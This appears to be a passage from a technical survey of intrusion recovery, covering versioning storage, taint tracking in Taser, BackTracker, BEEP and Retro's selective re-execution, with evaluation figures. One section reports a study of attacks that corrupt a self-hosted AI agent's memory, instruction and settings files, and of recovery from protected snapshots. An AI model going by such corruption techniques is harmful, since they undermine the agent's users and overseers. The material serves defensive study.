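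A later report, *Intrusion Detection, Diagnosis, and Recovery with Self-Securing Storage* (Strunk, Goodson and colleagues, 2002), suggests keeping old versions for one week to one month. That covers many break-ins that users take days or weeks to discover, but not those that stay hidden longer.

### Filling the space on purpose

An intruder who can't delete old versions can try to force the device to discard them by filling it up. Rewriting one file repeatedly fills the device with that file's old versions while the file stays the same size, so an ordinary limit on each user's disk space doesn't prevent this. At 100 MB per second, the 2 TB in the example would be full in under six hours.

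Strunk and colleagues consider three ways a full device could respond, and reject all of them:

- It could delete the oldest versions, but then the intruder has succeeded in destroying history.
- It could stop saving new versions. Earlier data would be safe, but the administrator could no longer trace what the intruder did next or separate it from later legitimate changes.
- It could refuse any request that needs a new version, which would stop everyone's work.

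They propose instead that the device watch for suspicious write patterns and slow down the machine responsible, which gives an administrator time to step in while other users keep working. The 2002 report adds a limit on each user's average rate of writing, but says this probably won't solve the problem completely. A patient intruder could stay just under the limit. In the example, writing an extra 40 GB a day would cut the window from 50 days to 25 without any sudden burst of activity. Once the space is full, someone with administrative access has to choose which history to delete.

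Later designs keep old versions inside solid-state drives, which suit the task because they already write new data to a fresh location and erase the old data later. Some accept compromises that Strunk and colleagues rejected. According to *A Policy-based Versioning SSD with Intel SGX* (2021), Project Almanac's drive keeps all versions until space runs short, then erases the oldest. *Device-Level Optimization Techniques for Solid-State Drives* (2025), a survey, describes RSSD, which moves old versions and logs to remote cloud storage. This makes the space much harder to fill, but RSSD then depends on a network and a second storage system.

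Another drive, FlashGuard, saves space by keeping overwritten data only if it was read first, since ransomware normally reads a file to encrypt it. *SxSSD* (2026) reports that a new implementation of FlashGuard increased write latency by only 0.86% on average, partly because most of the test workloads did little reading. The rule is less suitable for intrusions in general, because an intruder who knows the rule can overwrite a file without reading it first. Strunk and colleagues warn that almost any rule for discarding versions selectively can be abused in this way.

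### What old versions cannot show

Suppose the intruder changes the supplier's account number on Monday, and on Tuesday a clerk adds five new suppliers to the same file. Restoring the version from before the change would bring back the right account number but lose the new suppliers. The company needs a file with the right number and the new suppliers, but no such version ever existed, so the device cannot return it.

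The device also can't determine which of the two changes was legitimate, because it receives both as valid write requests, perhaps from the same account on the same machine. In their 2002 report, Strunk and colleagues say that a storage server can't distinguish legitimate users from "clever impostors". An administrator can restore the whole machine to its state before the break-in and then bring back users' later work piece by piece from the saved versions. Strunk and colleagues call that last step "potentially dangerous", because a file that looks legitimate may contain something the intruder planted.

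The audit log narrows the search by listing every file that a compromised machine changed during the break-in, though honest users may have made some of those changes. It can also help identify dependencies between files. If a machine reads one file and writes another immediately afterward, the second may depend on the first, as when a programmer compiles source code into a program. These links are guesses, because the device has no record of what happened inside the machine between the read and the write. The machine may also reread a file from its own memory without sending the device a request.

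Strunk and colleagues left the building of tools to trace such links for future work. Taser traces them with records made inside the operating system, and self-securing storage could protect those records. Before starting a repair, a database could also use a self-securing storage device to check that nobody had tampered with its transaction log.

### Restoring an AI agent's files

*Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (Chen, Denis and colleagues, 2026) tested both the protection of old versions and the loss of later work. It studied AI agents that run on a user's own computer and carry out tasks by running commands and editing files. These agents keep their memory, instructions and settings in ordinary files, and they must have permission to update some of them during normal work. The operating system may therefore be unable to tell a harmful update from a useful one.

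In the recovery experiment, the researchers took a snapshot of an agent's files, made one legitimate update, corrupted the files and then restored the snapshot. They stored the snapshot either under the agent's user account or under a separate account that the agent could not write to. In half the cases, the attack also destroyed any snapshot the agent could write to.

| Location of backups | Backups attacked? | Files restored? | Legitimate updates lost |
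|---|---|---|---|
| Separate account | No | Yes | 1 |
| Agent's own account | No | Yes | 1 |
| Separate account | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Agent's own account | Yes | No | Not applicable |

When the backups were attacked, only those outside the agent's reach survived. In a further test, Chen and colleagues restored the files from protected storage after eight kinds of corruption. The separate account gives weaker protection than Strunk and colleagues' device because it relies on the operating system's kernel, and an intruder who took over the kernel could reach those backups too.

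Each restoration lost one update because the researchers inserted exactly one after each snapshot. To estimate the loss in ordinary use, they examined 236 sessions without an attack. The median session changed one of the agent's memory, instruction or settings files. The average ranged from 0.15 files per session for coding tasks to 2.09 for operations tasks, in which the agent often adjusted its own settings. These figures apply to restoring a snapshot from the start of a single session. Multiplying them by the number of sessions in a month wouldn't give the loss for that month, because an agent may change the same file in many sessions.

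A device that kept every version would still have the lost update, and an administrator could copy it forward after the restoration. But someone would first have to confirm that the update was legitimate, and the agent's account may have made both the good and the bad changes. The researchers also didn't have to decide how far back to go, because they already knew their snapshot was clean.

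## Taser: removing tainted changes from a file system

Goel and colleagues built Taser for Linux. Unlike self-securing storage, it records inside the operating system which program made each change to a file and what that program had read beforehand.

Taser has three parts. The auditor logs system calls, the requests programs make to the operating system, for example to open a file, start another program or read from the network. After someone notices an attack, the analyzer uses the log to work out which files the attack affected, and the resolver repairs them.

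The auditor sends its log over a dedicated network to a second machine, so an intruder can't easily destroy it. Taser still relies on the first machine's kernel to report system calls accurately. Goel and colleagues tried two attack kits designed to take over the kernel, and both failed because the auditor's setup blocked writes to kernel memory and the loading of new kernel code. *vCause* (2026), a system for logs held in the cloud, guards against tampering at a later stage by letting an outside party check that nobody has altered the result of a trace. It adds less than 1% overhead on the monitored machines.

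### Tracing back to the intrusion point

An administrator usually notices a symptom first, such as a strange file. To trace the symptom back to the intrusion point, Taser uses a method from BackTracker, a tool King and Chen (2003) describe in *Backtracking Intrusions*. BackTracker reads the log backward and builds a graph of everything that could have affected the symptom.

Suppose an administrator finds a tampered login program at 10:00, and the log shows that an installer wrote the file at 9:40. BackTracker adds the installer to the graph with a time limit of 9:40. If the installer read one file at 9:30 and another at 9:50, BackTracker adds only the first, because the second read came too late to affect the write. It continues tracing back until it reaches the network connection the intruder used to get in.

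King and Chen tested BackTracker on a decoy machine that real intruders broke into. For one attack, the day's log contained 155,344 objects and about 1.2 million events. Tracing back from the symptom left 5,281 objects, and filtering cut these to 24. The filters drop files such as the shell history, a list of past commands that links each command-line session to earlier ones. They can also remove a real step in the attack, so an administrator may have to run BackTracker several times with different filters.

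The log does not capture every causal link between events. If an intruder steals a password and logs in with it a week later, BackTracker can trace the damage to that login but not to the theft.

In Taser, the administrator supplies a rough start time for the attack and chooses the intrusion point from the candidates the trace finds. The analyzer then processes the log forward from that point.

### How taint passes from one object to another

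Taser tracks taint through processes (running programs), files and sockets (network connections). It passes taint on in these cases:

- A tainted process starts another process, or sends it a message or signal.
- A tainted process changes a file's contents, name or attributes, meaning its permissions and ownership.
- A process runs a tainted file, or reads its contents, name or attributes.
- A tainted process writes to a socket, or a process reads from a tainted socket.

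Taser treats a file's contents, name and attributes as separate objects, so an intruder who changes only a file's permissions taints the permissions and not the contents. It also treats opening a file as reading the name of every directory on the path to it, so a process can become tainted by opening a file whose path includes a directory that the intruder created.

Applying every rule would mark much legitimate work as tainted, so Goel and colleagues defined a series of policies, each ignoring more links than the last.

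| Policy | Links it ignores |
|---|---|
| Conservative | None |
| NoI | Messages and signals between processes |
| NoIA | The above, and reading file attributes |
| NoIAN | The above, and reading file names |
| NoIANC | The above, and reading file contents |

Even NoIANC taints any process that a tainted process starts, anything a tainted process writes, and any process that runs a tainted file or reads from a tainted socket. The prototype did not include the Conservative policy because its analyzer did not handle messages and signals. The published results also leave out NoIA, which behaved much like NoI in early tests. They include a baseline called Snapshot, which treats everything after the attack as tainted. Its results are the best an ordinary backup could achieve, since it assumes a backup taken just before the attack.

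Administrators can also put files on a white list. If a tainted process writes to a white-listed file, Taser still reverts the file, but processes that read it do not become tainted.

### One attack under three policies

In one test attack, an ordinary user exploits a flaw to gain administrative control. He adds an account called root100 to the password file, hides 500 illegal pictures in another user's directory, and gives that user a tampered version of `ls`, the command that lists files, so the pictures don't show up. The victim later logs in, runs `ls` and creates two files of his own. After two days the attacker returns as root100 and adds two more pictures.

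At first, NoI and NoIAN marked every later remote login as tainted, because each login read the password file. Taser would have reverted everything those users did. Goel and colleagues put the password files on the white list and ran the analysis again.

One day after the attack, NoI still produced two false positives. The victim's command shell had looked up the name of the tampered `ls`, which tainted the shell and, in turn, the two files the victim created. NoIAN and NoIANC ignore name lookups, so they kept both files.

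A week after the attack, NoI had missed nothing, but it had seven false positives because the victim had kept working. It connected the attacker's second session to the first because the second session had opened root100's home directory, whose name was tainted. NoIAN and NoIANC ignored tainted names and had no other way to connect the two sessions, so they left the two extra pictures in place. If the password file had not been on the white list, NoIAN would have flagged the second login, but also every legitimate login.

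Goel and colleagues suggest running all the policies and comparing their output. Changes that every policy would undo are probably the attacker's. In this case the policies disagreed about only nine changes after a week, few enough for a person to check by hand.

### Rebuilding the files

The resolver needs a snapshot of the file system from before the attack. The simplest method, which the paper calls simple redo, restores the whole snapshot and then repeats in order every legitimate change made since it was taken. This is slow, and most of the work is unnecessary because the untainted files are already correct.

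Selective redo starts from the current file system and repairs only the tainted objects. The log records each new name or set of attributes in full, so the resolver can restore the last legitimate one directly. For file contents, the log records only the individual changes, so the resolver takes the file from the snapshot and repeats the legitimate writes up to the first tainted one. In a small example in the paper, simple redo repeats ten operations and selective redo repeats four.

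Both methods repeat recorded changes to files without rerunning the programs. If a legitimate program calculated a total from figures the attacker had altered, and the policy ignored reads of file contents, Taser keeps the wrong total. Taser also skips operations that failed, even if they failed only because of the attack. For example, if an intruder locked a user out of a file and she couldn't save her work, the repair does not save it. Retro reruns affected programs partly to correct such results.

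Conflicts arise when the chosen policy ignores a read, because a legitimate change can then depend on an earlier tainted change. Taser resolves most conflicts by keeping both versions or renaming something.

| Conflict | Taser's response |
|---|---|
| A user put a file in a directory the attacker created | Keeps the directory and adds ".nonexistent" to its name |
| A user deleted a file the attacker had renamed or altered | Brings the file back with ".removed" added to its name |
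| A user made a new file to replace one the attacker deleted | Keeps both, with a version number on the older one |
| A user edited a file's contents after the attacker did | Leaves the later edits for a person to merge |

Conflicts over file contents are the most serious, because the resolver has no general way to merge two sets of edits. In the test with a MySQL database, the attacker planted a login key, then came back six hours later and deleted some transactions. Honest clients kept updating the database after that. NoI and NoIAN returned the database files to their state just before the deletion, so the later honest updates were lost. Repairing individual transactions or rows could have kept many of them, but Taser treats a database table as a few large files.

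### Results and costs

The evaluation ran for about a week on a Linux machine that mainly served a photo-album website to simulated visitors. Goel and colleagues staged four attacks and two administrative mistakes, and determined the correct repairs by examining every changed file by hand. The table gives the results one week after each incident. Each pair of numbers shows false positives, then false negatives.

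| Scenario | Correct repairs | Snapshot | NoI | NoIAN | NoIANC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden pictures | 507 | 4,154 / 0 | 7 / 0 | 0 / 2 | 0 / 2 |
| Deleted source code | 739 | 5,338 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 |
| Altered grades file | 167 | 4,617 / 0 | 4 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 |
| Altered database | 3 | 2,557 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 2 |
| Software installed in the wrong place | 350 | 5,006 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
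| Guest account with a weak password | 39 | 4,982 / 0 | 11 / 0 | 11 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

All three of Taser's policies lost far less legitimate work than the ideal backup. But the low counts for NoI and NoIAN depend on white lists that the researchers adjusted after seeing the first results. In the guest-account and hidden-pictures scenarios, both policies produced many false positives until the researchers white-listed the shared files that caused them. An administrator repairing a real attack would not have the correct answer to check the results against.

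The counts also weight all errors equally. NoIANC's two errors in the database scenario were the two altered database files, so it removed the attacker's login key but left the deletions in place. The table omits the legitimate database updates lost under NoI and NoIAN because Taser classed them as conflicts, not as tainted. Kim and colleagues later used scenarios from this evaluation to compare Retro with Taser.

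Logging had little effect on the photo website. It produced 13.3 million entries a day, or 1.9 GB before compression, so a month's log would take about 57 GB. Under heavy load, logging slowed Linux kernel compilation by 0.6% and produced 8 GB of compressed logs a day, while it reduced a web server's throughput by 7.4% and produced 11 GB a day.

Analysis and repair together took under five minutes for an attack one day old and about an hour for one a week old. Searching the log took most of that time, and the repair took about a minute or less. These times exclude the administrator's work in choosing the intrusion point. Users can't save new work during the repair because the file system must stay unchanged.

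### Why taint spreads to almost everything

On a busy machine, taint spreads quickly through the few files that nearly every program uses. Once the password file has tainted someone's login, the taint passes to every program she starts, every file she saves and every program that reads one of those files. King and Chen expected changes to system files to soon taint all files and processes, even if the intruder didn't try to make this happen. An intruder who wanted to make recovery harder could touch every file on the machine.

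Long-running programs have the same effect. A web server may handle thousands of unrelated requests in a single process. If one is an attack and the process stays tainted until it exits, every later request looks like a consequence of the attack.

Taser reduces this problem by dividing the life of a server process into intervals. When the process reads from a different network connection, Taser starts a new interval without the taint, on the assumption that the process has begun unrelated work. The results in the table use these intervals. When Goel and colleagues repeated the guest-account scenario without intervals, false positives after a week rose from 11 to 701 under NoI, and from none to 126 under NoIANC. Both counts would have been higher if the web server had not regularly replaced its worker processes.

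### Testing a link by replaying it

*Correlating Multi-Session Attacks via Replay* (Shafique, Po and Goel, 2006) proposes identifying false dependencies by replaying a tainted login session with the shared file as it was before the attack, and checking whether the session behaves as it did originally. If the attacker logged in with an account he had added to the password file, the replayed login fails, which confirms the dependency.

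Programs rarely behave identically twice, so the method first replays each session several times with the attacker's version of the file to measure the normal variation. It compares the system calls in each run with those in the original run, counting the lines that are the same (c) and the lines that differ (d). It then calculates two ratios for the test run:

c ratio = c(test) ÷ c(min) + c(dev) ÷ c(mean)

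d ratio = d(test) ÷ d(max) − d(dev) ÷ d(mean)

The minimum, maximum, mean and deviation (dev) come from the earlier replays. The method accepts the dependency as real if the c ratio is below 1 and the d ratio is above 1, meaning the test run differed from the original more than normal variation would explain.

Shafique and colleagues tried this on an attack that spanned several sessions. By default, Taser would have marked all four sessions after the first break-in as tainted.

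| Later session | c ratio | d ratio | Judged dependent on the attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest user's remote login | 1.02 | 0.93 | No |
| Attacker's remote login | 0.70 | 7.87 | Yes |
| Attacker's file transfer | 0.53 | 1.99 | Yes |
| Honest user's file transfer | 1.02 | 0.94 | No |

All four judgments were correct, but the test covered only one staged attack, and the researchers did the replays by hand. The comparison is also so sensitive that, in separate tests, a minor upgrade of the file-transfer program registered as a real difference. An attacker who knew about the method could add random behaviour to his sessions to make them harder to classify.

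### Splitting long-running programs into units

Another approach is to record more precisely what happens inside a long-running program. *High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition* (Lee, Zhang and Xu, 2013) describes BEEP, which divides a program's execution into units that each handle one task, such as a web request or an email.

BEEP relies on the fact that long-running programs spend most of their time in a loop that waits for an event and then handles it. Lee and colleagues examined 94 such programs on Linux, including web servers, browsers and text editors, and found this structure in all of them. BEEP treats each pass through the loop as a unit. It finds the loops by observing the program during a few training runs, without needing the source code, and then modifies the program to log the start of each unit.

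One task may involve several units. In the Apache web server, one part of the program puts each incoming request in a queue, and another part takes it out and answers it. BEEP logs the memory operations that pass the request along and ignores memory that all tasks share, such as a common buffer for log messages. If BEEP logged operations on that buffer too, they would link every request to every other, much as the password file links every login.

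Lee and colleagues tested forward tracing on a machine in ordinary use. The attacker broke in through a file-transfer server, installed a backdoor and edited the user's shell history. Every new shell reads that history when it starts, so tracing with the standard Linux audit log tainted 348 processes and 512 files. Taser's intervals did not reduce these numbers, because the taint came from a file rather than a network connection. BEEP reduced them to 4 processes and 1 file.

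The intervals can also make Taser miss a real connection. In another test, a user clicked a link in a phishing email and the Firefox browser downloaded a malicious program. Firefox reads web pages in one thread (a separate line of execution within a program) and saves files in another, so Taser's rule failed to connect the download to the website. BEEP traced the download back to the email.

Lee and colleagues also traced 100 randomly chosen files back to their sources. On average, BEEP reduced the graphs from 95 processes and 188 files to 7 processes and 18 files. It slowed programs by less than 1.4% and enlarged the log by an average of 12%, although the increase for Firefox was 37%.

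These tests measured how well BEEP explained attacks and included no repairs. BEEP also has to be set up for each program, with training runs 10 to 200 times slower than normal. It treats any unprepared program as a single unit. If training never covers some way that work passes between units, a trace may miss part of an attack.

Later systems try to avoid the training. *MPI* (2017) adds annotations to programs to organize the log by high-level task, and reports cleaner graphs and lower overheads than BEEP. *Accurate, Low Cost and Instrumentation-Free* uses a model of each application's event loop to identify units from the event logs that Windows already produces, without modifying the applications.

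### False dependencies in current audit systems

Researchers now call the problem "dependency explosion", and it remains common. *A Benign Activity Extraction Method for Malignant Activity Identification using Data Provenance* (2025) reports that a graph can have more than a million links because of the volume of the logs and the use of simple rules, such as linking every process to the one that started it. *ProGQL* (2025) notes that existing tools infer dependencies mainly from the order of events, such as a read followed by a write.

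*SherAgent* (2026) found that existing investigation tools still returned many irrelevant items. It uses a language model to refine the search step by step, but warns that simply handing the investigation to one produces both false positives and false negatives.

Most of this work is meant for investigators, who can ignore an irrelevant item in a graph. A recovery system might undo someone's work because of the same item, so recovery needs more accurate links than investigation does. There is much less evidence on how these newer tools would perform in recovery than in investigation.

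Large logs make accuracy harder. LogGC, described in the dissertation *Selective logging for accurate, space efficient forensic analysis and reducible execution replay*, deletes entries about objects that can no longer affect anything. This makes logs about ten times smaller, reportedly without making investigations less accurate. *DEHYDRATOR* (2025) warns that deleting parts of a graph to save space can increase false negatives, and compresses the graph instead.

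## Retro: re-running only the work the attack changed

Taser repeats recorded changes to files without rerunning the programs that made them, and each of its policies gives wrong results for some attacks. Kim and colleagues designed Retro, a recovery system for Linux, to avoid both problems. Retro repairs the earliest damage, then checks each later action that used a repaired object and reruns the action only if its inputs have changed.

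### Eve's attack in full

The example of Eve and the password file comes from a longer attack. Besides her account, Eve leaves herself a second way back in, a web script that runs any command she sends it. Through one of these she installs a bot, a program that takes orders from her over the network. The line she adds to the shared PDF script, `texi2pdf`, restarts the bot whenever anyone makes a PDF.

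Nobody notices the attack. The administrator then creates an account for Alice, who logs in, edits a LaTeX file and runs `texi2pdf`. The repair has to remove Eve's account, web script, bot and extra line while keeping Alice's account and document.

### What the action history graph contains

Retro's action history graph has two kinds of object: data objects, such as files, and actor objects, such as processes. Each actor has a time-ordered series of actions, and each action links to the objects it read and the objects it changed.

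Retro's graph is similar in shape to BackTracker's, but its log holds more about each link. The log includes the details of every request a program made to the operating system and the result, so that Retro can later repeat the request or check whether the result would still be the same. For data read from files, the log stores only a short fingerprint, which is enough for a comparison and avoids storing the data twice.

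Retro also needs checkpoints, or saved copies, to roll objects back to. For files it uses ordinary snapshots of the file system, taken perhaps once a day. If someone deletes a file, Retro moves it to a special directory so that a repair can put the same file back. Retro can roll a process back only to the moment before the program starts, because saving a running program is difficult.

Kim and colleagues gave each type of object its own code, called a repair manager, which can roll the object back, rerun an action or compare the action's inputs. The repair program has no code specific to passwords or directories. Developers could therefore extend Retro to a database or a web browser by writing another manager.

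### The repair loop

The administrator reboots the machine to clear its memory and names the intrusion point. Retro then works through the graph in these steps:

1. It replaces the attack action with a harmless one. If the attack arrived over a network connection, Retro removes the data that came in. If a user ran a malicious program by mistake, Retro substitutes `/bin/true`, a program that does nothing. If the attack action was a write to a file, Retro substitutes a write of zero bytes.
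2. It rolls back the objects that the attack action changed.
3. From all the recorded actions that touched an object under repair, it takes the earliest one it has not yet dealt with.
4. It compares that action's inputs with the recorded ones. If they match and none of the action's outputs needs rebuilding, Retro skips the action.
5. Otherwise it rolls back the action's inputs and outputs, and the process if necessary, and runs the action again. The objects involved join those under repair.
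6. It returns to step 3 and stops when no actions remain.

The condition about outputs in step 4 matters because checkpoints can be old. If the last snapshot was taken at midnight and Eve changed the password file at noon, rolling the file back also removes the morning's legitimate changes. Retro restores them by repeating the recorded writes, without rerunning the programs that made them.

An action may also use different objects when Retro re-runs it. For example, a program may have failed to find a file the first time because Eve had deleted it. Once the repair has restored the file, the program finds it, and Retro adds a link from the file to the program.

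The table follows the loop through parts of Eve's attack, with her original network connection as the intrusion point.

| Recorded action | What has changed | What Retro does |
|---|---|---|
| Eve's session alters the password file and `texi2pdf` | Her commands never arrive | Restores both files |
| The administrator adds Alice | Eve's line is missing from the file | Adds Alice to the clean file |
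| Alice's login looks up her entry | The file is different, but her entry is the same | Repeats the lookup and skips the rest of the login |
| Eve logs in as eve | The account does not exist | Asks the administrator to confirm that it need not repeat the login |
| Alice runs `texi2pdf` | Eve's line is missing from the script | Reruns the script, but not the LaTeX programs it starts |

### Refinement: recording smaller pieces

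Comparing inputs saves little work if the recorded pieces are too large. Alice's login reads the password file, which has changed, so comparing whole files would make Retro rerun the whole login. It can't do that without Alice's computer. Retro therefore uses refinement, recording the same object or action at more than one level of detail.

Retro breaks a process into the separate requests it makes to the operating system, and some of its work into calls to library functions, which are pieces of standard code that many programs share. The login program finds Alice's entry by calling a function named `getpwnam`. Retro records that call as a separate actor, with "alice" as the input and her entry as the result. During repair, Retro first reruns only `getpwnam` on the clean file. If the function returns the same entry, the rest of the login could not have changed, so Retro does not rerun it.

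Retro also gives each file name in a directory its own object, so a program that opens one temporary file depends only on that name. This removes many of the false dependencies that the shared temporary directory would otherwise create. A program that lists the whole directory still depends on every name in it.

Retro divides directories into entries, but it treats the password file as one object. Kim and colleagues chose this because an intruder's program can write to the file directly, without calling the library, and a record of separate entries would then be wrong. Directories are safer to divide because every change to them goes through the kernel. For the password file, Retro saves work by rerunning a small function instead of a large program. It also keeps the coarser operating-system records throughout and falls back on them if the finer ones can't be trusted.

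If `getpwnam` had a bug, Eve could write a malformed line that took control of the login program while the function was reading the file. Retro would miss this because her influence would not reach the login through the function's result. Kim and colleagues assume that the library functions they cover can read such files safely.

### Re-running a program under supervision

When Alice's run of `texi2pdf` does need repeating, Retro restarts the script and controls it through Linux's debugging interface. Whenever the script is about to make a request to the operating system, Retro pauses it and compares the request with the log. If the request and its inputs are the same as before, Retro can return the recorded result; otherwise, it carries out the request.

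The clean script calls the same LaTeX programs with the same inputs, so Retro doesn't rerun them. Unlike the original script, it doesn't start Eve's bot, so Retro replaces the recorded request to start the bot with one that does nothing, then undoes everything the bot did. Alice's PDF was never wrong, because Eve's line only restarted the bot. If Eve had changed the instructions that the script passed to LaTeX, the inputs would have differed and Retro would have made the PDF again.

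A rerun program may make more, fewer, or different requests than it did originally, so matching the old and new requests is partly guesswork. Retro pairs them in order as best it can. In the worst case, it matches only the start and end of the program and repeats work it could have skipped, but Kim and colleagues say the result is still correct.

Some programs cannot be split up like this. A program can ask the kernel to make a file appear as part of its memory, then read the file without making further requests. Retro has no record of which parts of the file the program used or when, so it has to link the file to the whole process and rerun the process from the start.

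A rerun may also give a different result for reasons unrelated to the attack. Bailey, Bailis and colleagues report in *9th USENIX Symposium on Operating Systems Design and Implementation (OSDI ’10)* that a researcher at Retro's presentation asked which differences were acceptable. Nickolai Zeldovich, one of Retro's designers, answered that any result the original run could have produced was fair. That standard is reasonable for a temporary file name but poor for an identifier that other people have since relied on.

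### Alice's user ID

Kim and colleagues' own example contains such an identifier. With Eve's account gone, a plain rerun of `useradd alice` gives Alice a different account number. Linux uses this number to determine who owns each file and process, so Retro would have to repeat everything in Alice's session as well.

Retro solves this with a special rule for `useradd`. During repair, it first tries to add Alice under her original user ID. If that ID is available, her login and files need no repair. Otherwise, Retro reruns the full command.

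Alice's number on the repaired machine is higher than it would have been if Eve had never attacked. The difference is harmless, and allowing it avoids a great deal of rerunning. But someone had to notice the problem and write the rule. Other programs that assign numbers in sequence, such as those for invoices or support tickets, would probably each need a similar rule.

### Terminal output and network traffic

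Retro records what each user's terminal displayed, so that after a repair it can email the user any differences in the output.

For network traffic, Retro compares what the repaired programs would send with what they originally sent. If something differs, it pauses and offers three choices:

- Ignore the difference. This suits the attacker's own connections, such as Eve's session with her bot.
- Send the new data and wait for a reply. This suits requests that are safe to repeat, such as looking up the address of a website.
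- Have a person redo the exchange by hand. This may be necessary if, for instance, the server would now give a different answer to another machine that had delivered mail to it.

### Ten test attacks

Kim and colleagues tested Retro on ten attacks and mistakes. Two were real break-ins to a decoy machine that accepted any password for the administrator's account. They ran the machine for three weeks and chose the two break-ins that had damaged it in the most interesting ways. They designed two more cases to be especially hard for Retro and took the other six from Taser's evaluation.

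| Attack or mistake | Source | Help from a person |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder changes the administrator's password | Decoy machine | Ignore the administrator's failed login |
| Intruder scrubs the system logs | Decoy machine | None |
| Eve's attack | Designed for the test | Confirm that Eve's login needs no repeat |
| Intruder alters the remote-login server | Designed for the test | Redo the login sessions |
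| Hidden pictures | Taser | None |
| Deleted files | Taser | None |
| Altered grades file | Taser | None |
| Altered database | Taser | None |
| Wrong browser plugin | Taser | Redo the browsing, or ignore it |
| Guest account with a weak password | Taser | Confirm that Retro can drop the attacker's login |

Kim and colleagues say in their summary that six scenarios needed no help, two needed a confirmation and two needed manual work. Their detailed results show five, three and two, because the password attack also required one answer.

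Retro can restore work that an attack changed, but rerunning can't recover work that the attack prevented. Here, the intruder's new password locked the administrator out. On a clean machine the login would have succeeded, but nobody can know what the administrator would have done next.

A student changed the grades in a professor's file, and an accomplice copied the file. After the repair, the accomplice's copy command failed, so Retro prepared notices of the failure for the attackers' own sessions. An administrator who didn't want to alert an intruder would have to stop these notices.

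### How much the input comparison saves

Kim and colleagues measured the value of comparing inputs by repairing the first four attacks in the table with the comparison on and then off. With it off, Retro had to treat every link as real.

| Attack | Repaired with comparison: processes / functions / files | Repaired without it: processes / functions / files |
|---|---|---|
| Changed password | 1 / 2 / 4 | 430 / 20 / 274 |
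| Scrubbed logs | 59 / 0 / 40 | 60 / 0 / 40 |
| Eve's attack | 58 / 57 / 75 | 513 / 61 / 300 |
| Altered login server | 530 / 47 / 303 | 530 / 47 / 303 |

The comparison helped most with the changed password. Nearly every login reads the password file, so repair without the comparison spread to 430 processes and 274 files. The comparison showed that only the administrator's entry had changed, so Retro repaired just one process and four files. Scrubbing the logs affected hardly any legitimate work, so the comparison could reduce that repair very little. All 59 repaired processes belonged to the intruder's log-cleaning program.

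The comparison saved no work when the intruder had altered the login server. Everyone who logged in afterward had used the intruder's version of the program, so their sessions did depend on the attack. Retro couldn't rerun those sessions without the users' computers, so it prompted the administrator three times to redo a session by hand. Kim and colleagues concede that this would be impractical on a real system. They suggest that the administrator could instead inspect the files those sessions touched, which Retro identifies.

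Retro repaired all four attacks with no false positives or false negatives, but the tests were small. The legitimate work running alongside the attacks involved 16,239 requests to the operating system, whereas Taser's test machine produced 13.3 million log entries a day. A rerun would have many more chances to go wrong over a week on a busy server.

### Comparison with Taser

Kim and colleagues also compared Retro's results on the other six scenarios with those of Taser's four policies.

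| Scenario | Snapshot | NoI | NoIAN | NoIANC | Retro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden pictures | False positives | False positives | False negatives | False negatives | Correct |
| Deleted files | False positives | Correct | Correct | False negatives | Correct |
| Altered grades file | False positives | False positives | Correct | False negatives | Correct |
| Altered database | False positives | False positives | False positives | False negatives | Correct |
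| Wrong software installed | False positives | False positives | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Guest account with a weak password | False positives | False positives | False positives | Correct | Correct |

No single Taser policy was right in all six scenarios, and none was right for the hidden pictures or the altered database. Retro follows the same procedure every time, so the administrator doesn't have to choose a policy.

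The hidden pictures show why rerunning works better. Retro removed the pictures and ran the original `ls` in place of the attacker's version. With the pictures gone, the output matched what the victim had seen, so the repair went no further.

The database row is harder to interpret because Taser's own evaluation counted the lost updates as conflicts, not false positives. Retro's test was also easier. Taser's test used MySQL, a server that runs continuously and takes requests from many clients. Retro's used SQLite, which has no separate server, and the legitimate updates came from a script that Retro could run again. To repair a MySQL server, Retro would probably have to rerun it from startup, along with its clients' requests.

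Recovery in the browser case also depended on a person's decision. The administrator had installed the wrong plugin and downloaded some files before noticing. Retro could not repeat the browsing, and the administrator chose to leave it out, knowing that the browser had changed nothing worth keeping. Someone who needed the files would have had to download them again.

### The cost of recording and repair

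Kim and colleagues report that recording this much adds between 35% and 127% to the running time and produces between 4 and 150 GB of logs a day, depending on the workload. The table gives the results of their three tests, first with one processor core and then with a second core available for logging.

| Workload | Without Retro | With Retro | With Retro and a spare core | Logs per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
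| Compiling the Linux kernel | 295 seconds | 557 seconds | 351 seconds | 100–150 GB |
| Web server sending small files | 7,260 requests per second | 3,195 requests per second | 5,453 requests per second | 100–150 GB |
| Conference submission site | 20.4 requests per second | 15.1 requests per second | 20.0 requests per second | 4 GB |

Compiling the kernel took 89% longer with Retro, and sending small files took 127% longer. Both are close to the worst case because they consist largely of short requests to the operating system, and Retro has to log each one. A spare core cut the slowdown to between 18% and 33%.

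The conference site spends more of its time on its own calculations, so logging slowed it by only 35%, and by almost nothing with a spare core. The test workload imitated the last 30 minutes before a real submission deadline, when the site received an average of 2.1 requests per second. Even with Retro on a single core, the site could have handled about seven times that rate, so users would probably not have noticed the slowdown. The operator would still have had to store the logs.

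Some of the ways Retro reduces recording add work during repair. Retro does not log the data that certain predictable programs, such as the compiler `gcc`, read and write, so if an attack may have affected one of them, Retro has to rerun the whole program. According to Bailey and colleagues, Zeldovich said that Retro could record still less, but would then have to reconstruct more of the graph during repair.

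In a small test, an intruder added a line to a log file that a legitimate program later changed. Retro repaired this in 0.3 seconds when its own log held only the attack. When Kim and colleagues included the attack in the log of a kernel compilation, which was about 10,000 times larger, repair took 4.7 seconds. They describe this as ten times longer, but by their figures it is about 16 times. Repair time depended far more on how much the attack had touched than on the size of the log, because an index lets Retro find the entries for a given file or process directly. Taser needed about an hour for an attack one week old.

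The small test gives little information about larger repairs. After an attack like the altered login server, people would spend more time redoing sessions than the computer would need for the repair.

### An intact kernel

Kim and colleagues protect Retro with SELinux, a set of access restrictions built into Linux, but they acknowledge that people regularly discover security flaws in the kernel, which Retro has to rely on. If an attacker took control of the kernel, self-securing storage would preserve the log entries already written, but it could not guarantee that later entries were true, since they would come from the compromised kernel.

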